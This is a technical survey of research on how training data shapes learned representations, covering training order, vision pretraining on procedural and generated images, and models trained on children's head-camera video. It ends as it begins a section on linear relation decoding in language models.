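Two models trained on the same examples can still differ if the examples came in a different order. Park's experiment with 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic hints at this. When the cities were in the training data from the start, a linear probe could locate them as accurately as any other city. When they were added later, during fine-tuning that included the distance task, the probe's errors were nearly ten times as large as after fine-tuning on other tasks. Fine-tuning also used a lower learning rate and less data than the original training, so timing was not the only difference.

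Earlier training can influence later training through the optimiser's running record of past gradients, the order of the examples, and the path that the weights take, according to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The paper adds that researchers have no standard way to measure how much each one matters.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, isolated the last of them with an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Two small convolutional networks started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Mutlu then reset both optimisers and trained both networks on the same batches of all ten digits. Any difference that remained had to come from the weights the networks had at the start of this final phase.

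Within 10,000 updates, 16 of the 20 pairs reached a point where both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 points. Mutlu found that their representations still differed, with a history score (1 minus the average CKA at two layers) averaging 0.139. The two networks also gave different answers for about 3% of the images. In a longer run with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates, so the difference showed no sign of disappearing with common training. Five more pairs learned upright digits and digits turned by 90 degrees in opposite orders, and scored 0.162, so the effect does not depend on learning different classes at different times.

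The networks had mostly learned the same information but arranged it differently. With 500 labelled examples per digit, linear probes identified the digits almost equally well from either network. With 50 examples per digit, the probes did about half a point better on the networks that had learned 0–4 first.

These results don't establish how much of the difference comes from task order. Mutlu reports no comparison between networks that learned the tasks in the same order but with the images shuffled differently. If such pairs also scored about 0.14, task order would have no special effect, and any small early difference might lead to a similar gap. Lu and colleagues' experiments with infant-like images give better evidence about order, because shuffling the stages of visual development changed a specific property, shape bias, in a predictable direction.

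Changing the activation function may also affect how long the difference lasts. Mutlu's networks used ReLU, so a unit learns nothing from inputs that give it a negative value. Replacing ReLU with a version that keeps a small slope for negative values lowered the average history score after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. The score fell in all five pairs, though five is too few to be confident about the size of the effect.

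## Vision models trained on procedural and generated images

Networks trained on separate sets of photographs may learn similar representations partly because photographs of different subjects, such as cats and trucks, contain edges, shading and repeated textures. To find out how much a network can learn from this shared structure, researchers have trained networks on images that have some of it but mostly show nothing recognisable.

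A program or random process produces procedural images without using photographs. Images from text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion differ because those models learned from captioned photographs on the web.

### How a program makes an image

A fractal repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) explains that *pre-training* on fractals (training on them before the task of interest) needs no human labels. A formula $F$ produces each image $x = F(\theta, s)$ from a parameter $\theta$ and a random seed $s$, and the network learns to predict $\theta$ from $x$. Two fractals with the same $\theta$ but different seeds belong to one class, much like two photographs of lions.

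Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) compared fractals with several other image sources in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*. Their "dead leaves" program drops circles, triangles and rectangles of random size onto a canvas until they cover it. Later shapes hide parts of earlier ones, as near objects hide parts of distant ones in a photograph.

They also made random noise with some of the statistics of photographs. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. In photographs, the strength of a wave with frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 1, so waves ten times as fine are about a tenth as strong. The researchers gave their noise a similar falloff. In some versions they also limited the colours to a few dominant ones and adjusted the contrasts between neighbouring areas, which in photographs are mostly tiny and occasionally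 large.

Another source was StyleGAN, a network that turns random numbers into images. It normally trains on photographs, but Baradad, Wulff and colleagues left its weights random. Their best version used small edge-like filters, which gave the images lines and streaks.

In *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning*, Baradad, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 21,083 short graphics programs, called shaders, from Twitter and the website Shadertoy. Each program draws a moving pattern, and many of the Twitter programs have fewer than 280 characters of code. The researchers got different images from one program by capturing its pattern at different moments.

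In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and older OpenAI language models to write code that draws a shape, an object or a scene, such as a row of bicycles. Running the code produced about 80,000 pictures. Unlike noise, these pictures show particular things, although the language models had learned about those things from text and code.

Researchers worked out the natural spectrum by measuring photographs, so photographs influenced the design of several of these sources. But they did not directly affect the weights of the networks trained on the images.

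### From a dead leaves image to a label

Suppose the program has drawn an orange triangle that half covers a blue circle. The training method, MoCo v2, is contrastive like SimCLR and starts by making two distorted copies. One might show the tip of the triangle in a redder orange, and the other the place where the triangle crosses the circle. The network turns the copies into vectors $q$ and $k_+$ of length 1, and compares $q$ with the vectors $k_i$ of about 64,000 other images. Training lowers

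$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)+\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i/\tau)}$$

with $\tau = 0.2$. If $q$ has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner and 0.2 with a single other image, the fraction is $e^4/(e^4+e^1) = 0.95$. Keeping it high against thousands of images is much harder. The network must find something that the two copies share and most other images lack, such as a combination of colours, edge angles and corners.

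The researchers train a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs on 1.3 million images of coloured triangles. They then train a linear probe on the network's vectors for ImageNet's labelled photographs. If the probe is accurate, the features learned from triangles must already help distinguish real objects, such as lions and buses.

### Scores on photographs

The table combines ImageNet results from the three studies. All the networks are ResNet-50s, and all the trained ones used MoCo v2.

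| Training images | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.36 |
| Dead leaves | 20.00 |
| Fractals | 23.86 |
| Noise with natural spectrum, colours and contrasts | 35.28 |
| Drawings by language-model code | 36.16 |
| Untrained StyleGAN | 38.12 |
| Four procedural sources together | 40.06 |
| Shaders, blended | 44.83 |
| Shaders and language-model drawings, blended | 46.03 |
| Places (photographs of scenes) | 55.59 |
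| ImageNet photographs | 67.50 |

Places is a fairer comparison than ImageNet, because a network trained on ImageNet has already seen the tested classes. Training on the blended shaders closes 79% of the accuracy gap between random weights and training on Places. Baradad, Chen and colleagues report 38%, but they measure from the untrained StyleGAN. Architecture alone contributes little, although random weights do better than guessing, which would get 0.1%.

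The comparison could be slightly unfair in either direction. Earlier researchers had tuned the training settings for ImageNet photographs, which may put the procedural images at a disadvantage. But Baradad, Chen and colleagues chose how to blend the shaders partly by how close the results came to ImageNet photographs, which may help the procedural images on this test.

On other tests the gap was smaller. Across seven sets of everyday images, from pets to house numbers, the shader network averaged 57.2% and the Places network 59.7%. On four sets of medical and aerial images, they scored 84.1% and 84.2%, while a network with random weights scored 54.3%. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because on one of the four tests, which was for an eye disease, every network in a smaller 2021 experiment scored 74%, and so did a classifier that used raw pixels.

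### Variety and realism

In that smaller experiment, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues added natural statistics to noise step by step. They used a network based on AlexNet and tested it on a hundred ImageNet classes. Random weights scored 21%, and training on Places gave 55%. Noise with only a natural spectrum gave 31%. Adding natural-like colours raised this to 37%, and adding natural contrasts raised it to 40%. Among the dead leaves images, upright squares gave 35%, rotated squares 37% and a mixture of shapes 39%.

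A roughly natural spectrum therefore helped but was far from enough. Most of the image sets had one, and small differences in the slope $\alpha$ hardly predicted which sets would do better.

The researchers then compared realism with variety, using the features of the Inception network. They measured realism by precision, the share of generated images that lay among the photographs in this feature space, and variety by recall, the share of photographs that lay among the generated images. A set of realistic computer renderings that all show a few blocks on a table has high precision and low recall.

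Accuracy correlated positively with recall (0.83) and negatively with precision (−0.67). The more realistic sets were usually less varied, and after the researchers accounted for recall, precision had a weak positive correlation with accuracy (0.22), so realism itself did not do harm. These correlations come from a small number of image sets that differ in many ways. Inception also learned its features from ImageNet, so the measure gives most weight to the kinds of variety that matter for ImageNet.

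Baradad, Chen and colleagues tested variety more directly by changing the number of shaders while keeping the number of images at 100,000. With a ResNet-18 and the same hundred classes, accuracy rose from 42.3% with 1,089 randomly chosen shaders to 47.7% with the full set, or about 1.3 points each time the number of shaders doubled. Training on Places gave 52.2%. Accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as shaders were added, but nobody knows whether it would keep rising far enough to match Places. Adding more images from the same shaders helped much less. In the large experiment, drawing new images for each of the 200 passes raised accuracy only from 44.83% to 45.24%.

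Varied images are also less useful if the network can meet the training objective with simple cues. Without blending, the full set of shaders gave only 30.25% accuracy. The researchers suspected that the network was telling programs apart by cues such as background colour. On the smaller Twitter set, it identified the right partner for an image only 12.5% of the time, compared with 92.2% for ImageNet photographs, because it confused images from the same program. Blending, which averaged six images at a time with random weights, removed some of these cues and raised accuracy for the full set to 44.83%. It lowered accuracy for StyleGAN images, from 38.12% to 31.73%. The usefulness of an image set therefore depends partly on the training objective.

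The language-model drawings had recognisable objects, but they scored only 0.9 points more than the noise with natural statistics, and less than the untrained StyleGAN and the blended shaders. After looking at the pictures, Sharma and colleagues attributed this to missing texture. Blending the drawings with shaders gave 46.03%, 1.2 points more than shaders alone, but the gain was only 0.1 points on a test that used nearest neighbours instead of a probe. This is weak evidence that the objects helped, since any new source of images might have added as much.

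### What photographs add

A linear probe trains on over a million labelled photographs, which may hide weaknesses in a representation. *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues, 2025) avoids training any weights on photographs. Its method stores the vectors of labelled photographs and gives each new photograph the most common label among its nearest neighbours.

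They trained small vision transformers with DINO, an objective that trains a model to give part of an image a vector similar to that of the whole. They made their best procedural set by using the colours in one shader image to cut out regions from two others, then blending the results. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Flowers | Birds | Food | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
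| None (random weights) | 11.2 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Shaders, cut and blended | 75.2 | 27.1 | 48.7 | 37.9 |
| Places | 59.5 | 19.1 | 47.8 | 47.3 |
| ImageNet | 83.4 | 55.2 | 64.5 | 68.9 |

The shader network outperformed the Places network on flowers and birds, though neither had trained on photographs chosen to show them. Telling flower species apart depends a lot on colour, outline and petal arrangement, and shaders contain plenty of colours and shapes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the Places network had used some of its capacity for associations between objects in scenes, which don't help with flowers. The ImageNet network, which had trained on many animals and plants, was still twice as accurate as the shader network on birds.

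Networks trained on generic images also learned much of what people use to judge whether two pictures look alike. In a test where people chose which of two images was more similar to a third, the shader network agreed with them 82.4% of the time, less than one percentage point below the Places network's rate. The images differed in layout, pose and content as well as colour.

To find the source of the remaining ImageNet gap, the researchers coloured each part of a photograph by its vector. The shader network separated a bicycle from its background, but gave the spokes and centre of a wheel quite different vectors, while the networks trained on photographs gave them similar ones. In another example, the shader network separated the face and hand of a dial, and the nearest neighbour it found had regions that looked right but belonged to another class.

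A simple explanation is that DINO learns to match parts of an image with the whole. Hubs and spokes look different, but they appear together in photographs of bicycles and not in shader images, so a network trained on the photographs gives them similar vectors. This is the co-occurrence argument for word vectors applied to parts of an image. It also suggests that a network can learn edges, colours, textures and outlines from almost any varied images, but needs images of an object to learn that two dissimilar parts belong to it.

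The evidence for this division is mostly a few examples that the researchers chose after seeing the network's mistakes. They could test the division by inventing objects with dissimilar parts that always appear together, adding these objects to the procedural images, and checking whether the network joins the parts. If the network joined them only for invented objects in its training images, co-occurrence would be a much stronger explanation.

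### Fine-tuning and a warm-up with brackets

Some networks trained first on synthetic images seem to perform as well as those trained first on photographs. In *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Very Limited Synthesized Images*, Nakamura, Kataoka and colleagues (2023) first trained a network on just 21,000 fractal images, one for each class. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it matched or surpassed a network that had first trained on 14 million photographs.

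Fine-tuning changes every weight, so the final features may come largely from the ImageNet photographs. Baradad, Chen and colleagues found that differences between image sets became small after fine-tuning, so they preferred a linear probe. The fractal result shows that procedural images can provide a good starting point, but not that fractals teach the same features as photographs.

A vision model's starting point can come from data other than images. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave vision transformers a short "warm-up" on sequences of nested brackets. A vision transformer normally cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector with a learned layer. The researchers bypassed this layer and gave each bracket symbol a fixed random vector. They hid half of the closing brackets and trained the network to fill them in. In "(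 [ ? )", for example, the missing symbol must be "]". Predicting the hidden brackets requires tracking which brackets are still open, sometimes across a long sequence.

The warm-up used 3.8 million sequences, or 1% of the training budget. The researchers then discarded the bracket vectors and trained the network on photographs in the usual way. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.49% to 79.21%. In another comparison, a network with the warm-up reached the usual accuracy with 28% fewer image examples. The full budget of 385 million examples amounts to about 300 passes through ImageNet, so the network needed fewer passes through the same photographs.

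To find out why brackets help, Shinnick and colleagues varied the warm-up of a smaller network and then trained it on CIFAR-100.

| Warm-up | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.52 |
| Nested brackets | 71.98 |
| Brackets that may cross, as in "( [ ) ]" | 70.11 |
| Nested brackets in shuffled order | 67.22 |
| A string followed by an exact copy | 66.44 |
| Nested brackets, keeping only the first four layers | 68.91 |
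| Nested brackets, keeping only the last four layers | 71.66 |

Shuffling the sequences kept the number of each symbol the same but removed the benefit, so the order of the brackets must matter. Most of the gain was in the last four layers, whereas training on images usually helps later tasks mainly through the early layers. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the network learns general ways of handling hierarchies and connections between distant tokens. The results fit this conclusion but don't show that the network uses any such mechanism on photographs.

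They also call copying the simplest of their languages and suggest that it lacks the structure needed to help. In standard formal language theory, however, copying strings of any length is harder to describe than nesting brackets. The comparison therefore supports the claim that nesting helps more than it supports any general rule about complexity.

Fractal images gave a smaller improvement on ImageNet, to 78.06%, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100. But the researchers reset the patch layer after the fractal warm-up to match the bracket procedure, which may have erased some of what the network had learned from the fractals.

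In these experiments, the architecture and the photographs stayed the same, and the data used for earlier training changed how well the network learned from the photographs. This effect is small compared with that of the photographs, but it means some of a network's inductive bias can come from data.

### Images from text-to-image models

Text-to-image models can produce pictures of bicycles with spokes and hubs in the right places because they learned from photographs of bicycles. Training a network on their output therefore tests how much useful information from photographs the generator passes on, not whether the network can learn without photographs.

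*StableRep* (2023) uses contrastive training that treats several images generated from the same prompt as matches. When captions were added to the training, a network trained on 20 million images from Stable Diffusion was more accurate than CLIP trained on 50 million real images. Stable Diffusion had itself been trained on a large collection of web images, so this result does not show that fewer photographs were needed overall.

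Results depend strongly on the generator and prompt. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025. With each generator, they made 500 pictures of each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 classifier on them. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on real photographs and on new pictures from the same generator.

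| Training images | Real photographs (%) | Generated pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 |

Classifiers trained on images from newer generators mostly did worse on photographs, though results did not worsen with every new generator. These figures can't be compared with the probe scores for noise and shaders, because the probes were trained on labelled photographs and these classifiers were trained without any photographs.

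The classifiers had learned from the generated pictures, since they did well on new ones from the same generator, but the pictures were too alike. Newer image generators often put one clear object in the centre of a plain or blurred background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real photographs with at least one generated picture nearby in CLIP's feature space, and found that classifiers did better when coverage was higher. Realistic pictures, like procedural images, were of limited use when they lacked variety.

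Detailed prompts increased coverage and accuracy, especially for newer generators. But the researchers created these prompts by having a language model describe the real training photographs, so the prompts also passed on information about the photographs' contents.

Texture improved much less. To test texture separately, the researchers trained some classifiers on only 9 × 9 pixel patches and others on only a map of how far away each surface was. The gap between real and generated images was larger for the patches. Part of the problem is how generators compress images. Passing real photographs through the compression step of Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered accuracy only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but when the classifier was given only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. Compression therefore damages fine detail but explains little of the overall fall to 45.5%.

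The settings may explain some of the decline. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used the same guidance value for all the generators. Guidance controls how strictly a generator follows its prompt, at the expense of variety. *StableRep* reports that generated images can match real ones as training data when this value is set properly, and *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) uses different values for different generators. That paper also finds large differences between classes. For ten classes chosen because Stable Diffusion handled them well, adding generated images improved accuracy about as much as adding real ones, and sometimes more. The sweatshirt class did well with every generator.

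According to Adamkiewicz and colleagues, Geng and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training some networks on images generated by Stable Diffusion and others on relevant images retrieved from its training set. The networks trained on retrieved images consistently did better on tests with real images, so the generator had lost some of the useful information in its training data.

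## Models trained on the experience of young children

Video from a camera on a child's head shows many real objects, but mostly in the same few rooms, whereas procedural images are varied but rarely show real objects. Researchers train networks on such video to find out how much a general-purpose learner can pick up from what one child sees and hears, and whether it needs built-in knowledge of objects or words.

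### What the head cameras recorded

Most of this work uses SAYCam, a dataset of videos that three families recorded (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021). One child, Sam, lived in Australia, and the other two, Alice and Asa, lived in the United States. All three families spoke only English, none of the children had siblings at the time, and each mother was a psychologist. Starting at six to eight months old, each child wore a headband camera with a fisheye lens for about two hours a week. Sam and Alice continued until they were about two and a half, and Asa until he was two. The videos total about 500 hours, with roughly 200 from Sam and 140 from each of the others.

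A head camera records whatever is in front of the child, so the frames are often blurred, badly lit or cut off at the edge, and successive frames are nearly identical. People who take photographs for the web usually choose a subject, frame it and wait for decent light. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) used vectors from a large trained network to compare equal-sized samples of Sam's video and ImageNet, and found less variety in the video. Some things also appeared in the video far more often than others. When they labelled part of it, "mom" and "book" had so many more frames than any other class that they left both out of their test.

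Children see individual objects in many different ways. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, recorded children and their parents playing with 24 toys and found that the children's views were more diverse than the adults'. They also trained classifiers that generalised better by simulating the children's distribution of views. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) uses head-camera video of 87 mealtimes and proposes that infants can generalise from few examples because they see the same objects repeatedly.

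### A separate network for each child

Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained a small convolutional network on each child's video, without labels. They cut the video into episodes of 288 seconds and trained the network to predict which episode a frame came from. For 200 hours of video, there are 2,500 possible answers. A child may turn around many times in five minutes, but the room, the people and the toys mostly stay the same. The network therefore has to learn features that change slowly and ignore those that change whenever the child's head turns.

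The researchers then tested each network with a linear probe on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 20.9% for Sam's network, 18.1% for Alice's and 17.6% for Asa's, compared with 1.2% for an untrained network. On two easier tests, one using frames from Sam's video and the other using videos of toys, the networks sometimes did better than a network trained on ImageNet. The networks trained on Alice's and Asa's video also did well on Sam's frames, so what they had learned was not limited to the appearance of one home.

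The training objective also affected accuracy. The contrastive method MoCo v2, trained on Sam's video, reached only 16.4% on ImageNet. The gap between this score and that of Sam's network was slightly larger than the gap between Sam's network and Asa's. Orhan and colleagues suggest that contrastive methods are poorly suited to long videos because training separates the vectors of frames recorded far apart, even when the frames look alike.

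### Comparing 200 hours of different video

A model trained on a child's video may score low because the video is the wrong kind of data or because there is too little of it. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) tried to separate these explanations by training the same vision transformer on several datasets with DINO, the objective that matches parts of an image with the whole.

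Two of the comparison sets were 200-hour samples of other video. Ego4D comes from head cameras worn by adults, and Kinetics consists of YouTube clips of people doing things, mostly under ten seconds long. The table gives average scores on nine tests of recognising objects and places or outlining objects, as a percentage of the score after training on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Relative score (%) |
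|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |
| Asa, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| Ego4D, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Alice, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Sam, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| 10% of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| All three children | 70.2 |
| Kinetics, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| All of ImageNet | 100.0 |

Sam's video contains about 3.5 million frames at the rate used for training, but a model trained on it did no better than one trained on 128,000 ImageNet photographs. Neither the child's viewpoint nor the small number of people filming seems to be the problem, since the adults' video from Ego4D, probably recorded by about 50 people, did slightly worse. Kinetics did better for the same number of hours, perhaps because its scenes change every few seconds. These differences are only a few points, and results varied a lot from test to test, so the order of the video datasets is uncertain.

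Repetition also makes it hard to separate the effects of a dataset's size from those of its distribution, because even ten thousand frames of one kitchen contain little variety. For example, the network trained on Sam's video responded more to backgrounds, and less to the main object, than the one trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on 10% or 1% of ImageNet showed the same tendency, so the cause is more likely a shortage of different objects against different backgrounds than the child's point of view.

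Orhan and Lake also compared the representations directly. They averaged the vectors for each ImageNet class, reduced the averages to two dimensions, and tested how well a linear regression could predict one network's arrangement of the classes from another's. Networks trained on the children's video were most similar to the one trained on Ego4D, scoring 93.1 out of 100, compared with 90.4 to 91.4 for those trained on Kinetics and the ImageNet subsets. Networks trained on similar data thus had more similar representations, but the differences are small, and reducing the averages to two dimensions distorts distances.

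Other models learned to generate images by predicting a picture piece by piece. Given the top half of an unfamiliar picture, a model trained on Sam's video could usually continue the colour, texture and rough outline of an object, but it drew implausible legs on a dog. A model trained on all of ImageNet was much better at such details.

### Learning from clips instead of frames

A network that processes single frames cannot learn how things move. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a transformer with 633 million parameters on video clips of about four seconds. They divided each clip into small blocks of space and time, hid 90% of the blocks, and trained the model to fill in the missing pixels.

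To test the model, the researchers fine-tuned it on 10 or 50 labelled clips of each action, such as pouring something until it overflows. The model trained on Sam's video did about as well as one trained on 200 hours of Kinetics, and much better than one with no earlier training. Adding Alice's and Asa's video did not help, which the researchers attribute to some dark, low-quality clips.

Training on clips also improved the recognition of objects in still images. After fine-tuning on 2% of ImageNet's labelled photographs, the video model scored 69%, compared with 57% for a model trained on single frames of the same video. The video model led by 12 points on stylised images and 9 points on sketches, so it may rely more on shape than the single-frame model does. Hermann and colleagues' augmentation experiments and Lu and colleagues' simulated infant vision raised shape bias by changing the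 images, whereas these two models used the same recordings and architecture but different training tasks. The video task also hid more of each frame (90% instead of 80%), so motion may not explain the whole difference.

### Linking words to objects

When a parent says "there's the bucket", a bucket is sometimes in view. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such pairings are enough to learn what words refer to. The training data were 37,500 transcribed utterances and 600,000 frames recorded at about the same time, taken from 61 hours of Sam's video. One network, already trained on Sam's video without labels, turned each frame into a vector. Another turned each word into a vector and averaged these over the utterance. Training with a contrastive loss like CLIP's moved the vectors of matching frames and utterances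 closer together. The researchers call the model Child's View for Contrastive Learning (CVCL).

The test resembles one that psychologists use with infants. The model received a word and four images, and its answer was the image whose vector was closest to the word's. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. One version used frames from Sam's video and covered 22 words, and the other used photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background.

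| Model | Sam's frames (%) | Objects on white (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| CVCL, utterances shuffled | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| CVCL, random image network | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Linear probe trained on labelled images | 81.6 | 90.7 |

The shuffled version trained on the same frames and utterances, but with each utterance paired with the wrong frame, and its accuracy fell almost to chance. CVCL must therefore have learned from the co-occurrence of words and images. Words with similar vectors also tended to refer to things with similar image vectors, with a correlation of 0.37.

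CVCL came within about 5 points of CLIP on Sam's frames, although CLIP had trained on far more images. This comparison makes CVCL look closer to CLIP than it is, because some of the frames are hard to label. For example, a frame labelled "floor" may also show a hand and a toy. On clear pictures of single objects, CLIP was almost perfect, while CVCL did only modestly better than guessing. Sam's recordings were enough for CVCL to learn many words as they apply in his home, but not to recognise most new examples in a very different setting.

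### Differences between the children

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the CVCL experiment with all three children, using automatic transcripts, to check whether its success depended on something unusual about Sam's recordings. With 41 kinds of object and four images to choose from, accuracy was 51% for Sam, 49% for Asa and 43% for Alice. Each model was tested on frames from its own child's video, so the tests may not have been equally hard.

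After watching some of the recordings, the researchers suspected that Alice's model did worse because her parents often talked to each other about things out of view. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) studies how well speech matches what children see in a larger sample, with 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children. To test whether this match affects how well a model learns, researchers could train one model on well-matched utterances from one child's recordings and another on an equal number of poorly matched ones from the same recordings.

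Vong and Lake also found that training on about 3.5 times as much of Sam's data raised accuracy on the original 22 words only from 56.9% to 63.2%. Neither replacing the simple word-averaging network with a transformer nor adding next-word prediction consistently improved results. They conclude that the dataset matters more than the choice of model. This holds for the choices they tried, but they varied only the language network and its objective, and used the same type of image network throughout.

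### More video from more families

For *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) collected 868 hours of video from 31 families with a sharper camera. Its taller field of view can show an adult's face and the toy in a child's hands in the same frame. They trained vision transformers on this and other data with DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. They then froze the networks and tested how well they could recognise ImageNet classes, estimate the distance to surfaces (where a lower score is better), and label the regions of a scene.

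| Training data | ImageNet probe (%) | Distance error | Region score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 1.4 | 0.886 | 0.5 |
| SAYCam | 52.5 | 0.518 | 21.1 |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2 | 0.526 | 22.0 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 430 hours | 53.3 | 0.511 | 22.5 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 868 hours | 53.3 | 0.505 | 22.8 |
| Ego4D | 54.4 | 0.525 | 23.8 |
| ImageNet | 77.6 | 0.456 | 34.7 |

A better camera and many more families made almost no difference, and doubling the amount of BabyView video left ImageNet accuracy unchanged. Models trained on ImageNet scored 23 points higher than those trained on Ego4D, even though ImageNet has far fewer images than any of the video datasets. The main cause must therefore be the kind of images rather than their number. The problem isn't specific to children's video, since models trained on adults' video also did poorly.

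ImageNet's advantage on the first test comes partly from training on the tested classes, but its lead was also large on the region test, which uses other photographs. On both tests, training on the largest set of children's video improved on random weights by roughly two thirds as much as training on ImageNet did. For distance, it improved on them by 89% as much. One reason may be that any room has surfaces at many distances but only a few of the world's thousands of kinds of object.

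The training method also mattered a great deal. On the same 430 hours of BabyView, a transformer trained with DINOv2 reached 52.2% on ImageNet, while a similar one trained with MoCo v3 reached 27.3%. This gap is far larger than any difference among the head-camera datasets. It is therefore risky to judge how much can be learned from a child's experience by one network's score, because a better method might get much more from the same video.

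Long and colleagues used networks trained on different fractions of the video to estimate that DINOv2 would need more than 10 million hours of footage to match human accuracy on ImageNet. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had only about 11,000 waking hours by the age of two and a half. But human accuracy on ImageNet is too demanding a target for a comparison with children, because toddlers do not know all of its thousand classes.

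The estimate based on the 2024 video models was more hopeful, with a hundred times as much of Sam's video adding over 30 points on one of the action tests. The two estimates use different tasks and training methods, and Orhan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model while Long and colleagues froze theirs. Both estimates also extend a simple trend far beyond the available data.

Newer projects train models on sight and language together. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) uses SAYCam to train a model that can handle videos, single images and conversations. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) trains CLIP-style and text-generating models on BabyView, and compares BabyView with Ego4D and HowTo videos.

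### Language models with a child's supply of words

Size and distribution are easier to separate in text, because researchers can take the same number of words from each source. Long and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on transcripts from BabyView, SAYCam and CHILDES, an archive of hand-transcribed conversations with children. They tested how often each model preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing would score 50%.

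With 1.7 million training words, accuracy was 63.5%, 63.3% and 63.7% for the three sources. It rose to 78.3% with 24.5 million words from CHILDES. The amount of text therefore mattered much more than its source. However, all three sources consist mostly of everyday talk around small children, so the result does not show how such talk would compare with the same number of words from Wikipedia.

The BabyLM challenge, a competition for models trained on little text, allows 10 to 100 million words. Long and colleagues point out that its texts are meant to approximate the language a ten-year-old could have encountered, and that they include Wikipedia. Good results in the challenge are therefore weak evidence about what a toddler could learn from conversation alone.

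### Built-in knowledge and the child's own part

The networks in the SAYCam vision experiments started with random weights and no knowledge of objects, people or words. Their results are good evidence that a learner can form useful visual categories, and link some words to them, without such knowledge. The results don't show that children lack this knowledge, since it could be built into children even if a network can learn these categories and words without it.

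The networks also had help from their training method and from labels. DINO learns by matching cropped and recoloured copies of a frame, which in effect builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when its colour or framing changes. Labels helped during testing, because the ImageNet probes were trained on far more labelled photographs than any child receives. In *Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences*, Aw, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that using labels in this way limits what earlier studies can show about learning from experience. CVCL avoids most of this problem, because its words came from people talking around Sam and it needed no labelled examples for the test.

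The networks' failures also do not show that built-in knowledge is necessary. The recordings cover only a small part of each child's life. The networks could not pick up a cup, feel its weight or turn it to see the handle, and they got no response when they got a word wrong. They also usually processed the frames in random order. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* project describes how infants' views are stable and change slowly in the first months, then become more varied as the infants reach and crawl. Its researchers trained models on these stages in sequence to study the effect of order.

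Children also choose much of what they see. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) uses eye tracking to crop head-camera video around where toddlers looked, and compares this with other ways of cropping, including random gaze. Head-camera video alone records these choices less precisely, because the camera follows the child's head rather than their eyes. If infants are born with a tendency to look at faces or hands, that tendency already affects what the video shows, and a network trained on the video could benefit without having the tendency itself.

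## Counting facts in the pretraining corpus to predict linear representations

Jiang and colleagues' theory explains why training tends to produce linear structure, but real models represent some relations much more linearly than others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether the frequency of the facts explains this difference. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a musician and an instrument, appear together in the public training corpora of language models.

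### From Miles Davis to the trumpet

"Miles Davis plays the trumpet" links a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (trumpet) through a relation (playing an instrument). When a language model processes the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", its early and middle layers gather information about the musician in the vector at "Davis". Call this vector $s$. At the end of the prompt, the last layer produces another vector, $o$, which the model uses to score every possible next token. Many nonlinear layers separate $s$ from $o$, but Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations one simple formula approximates them all:

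$$o \approx Ws + b$$

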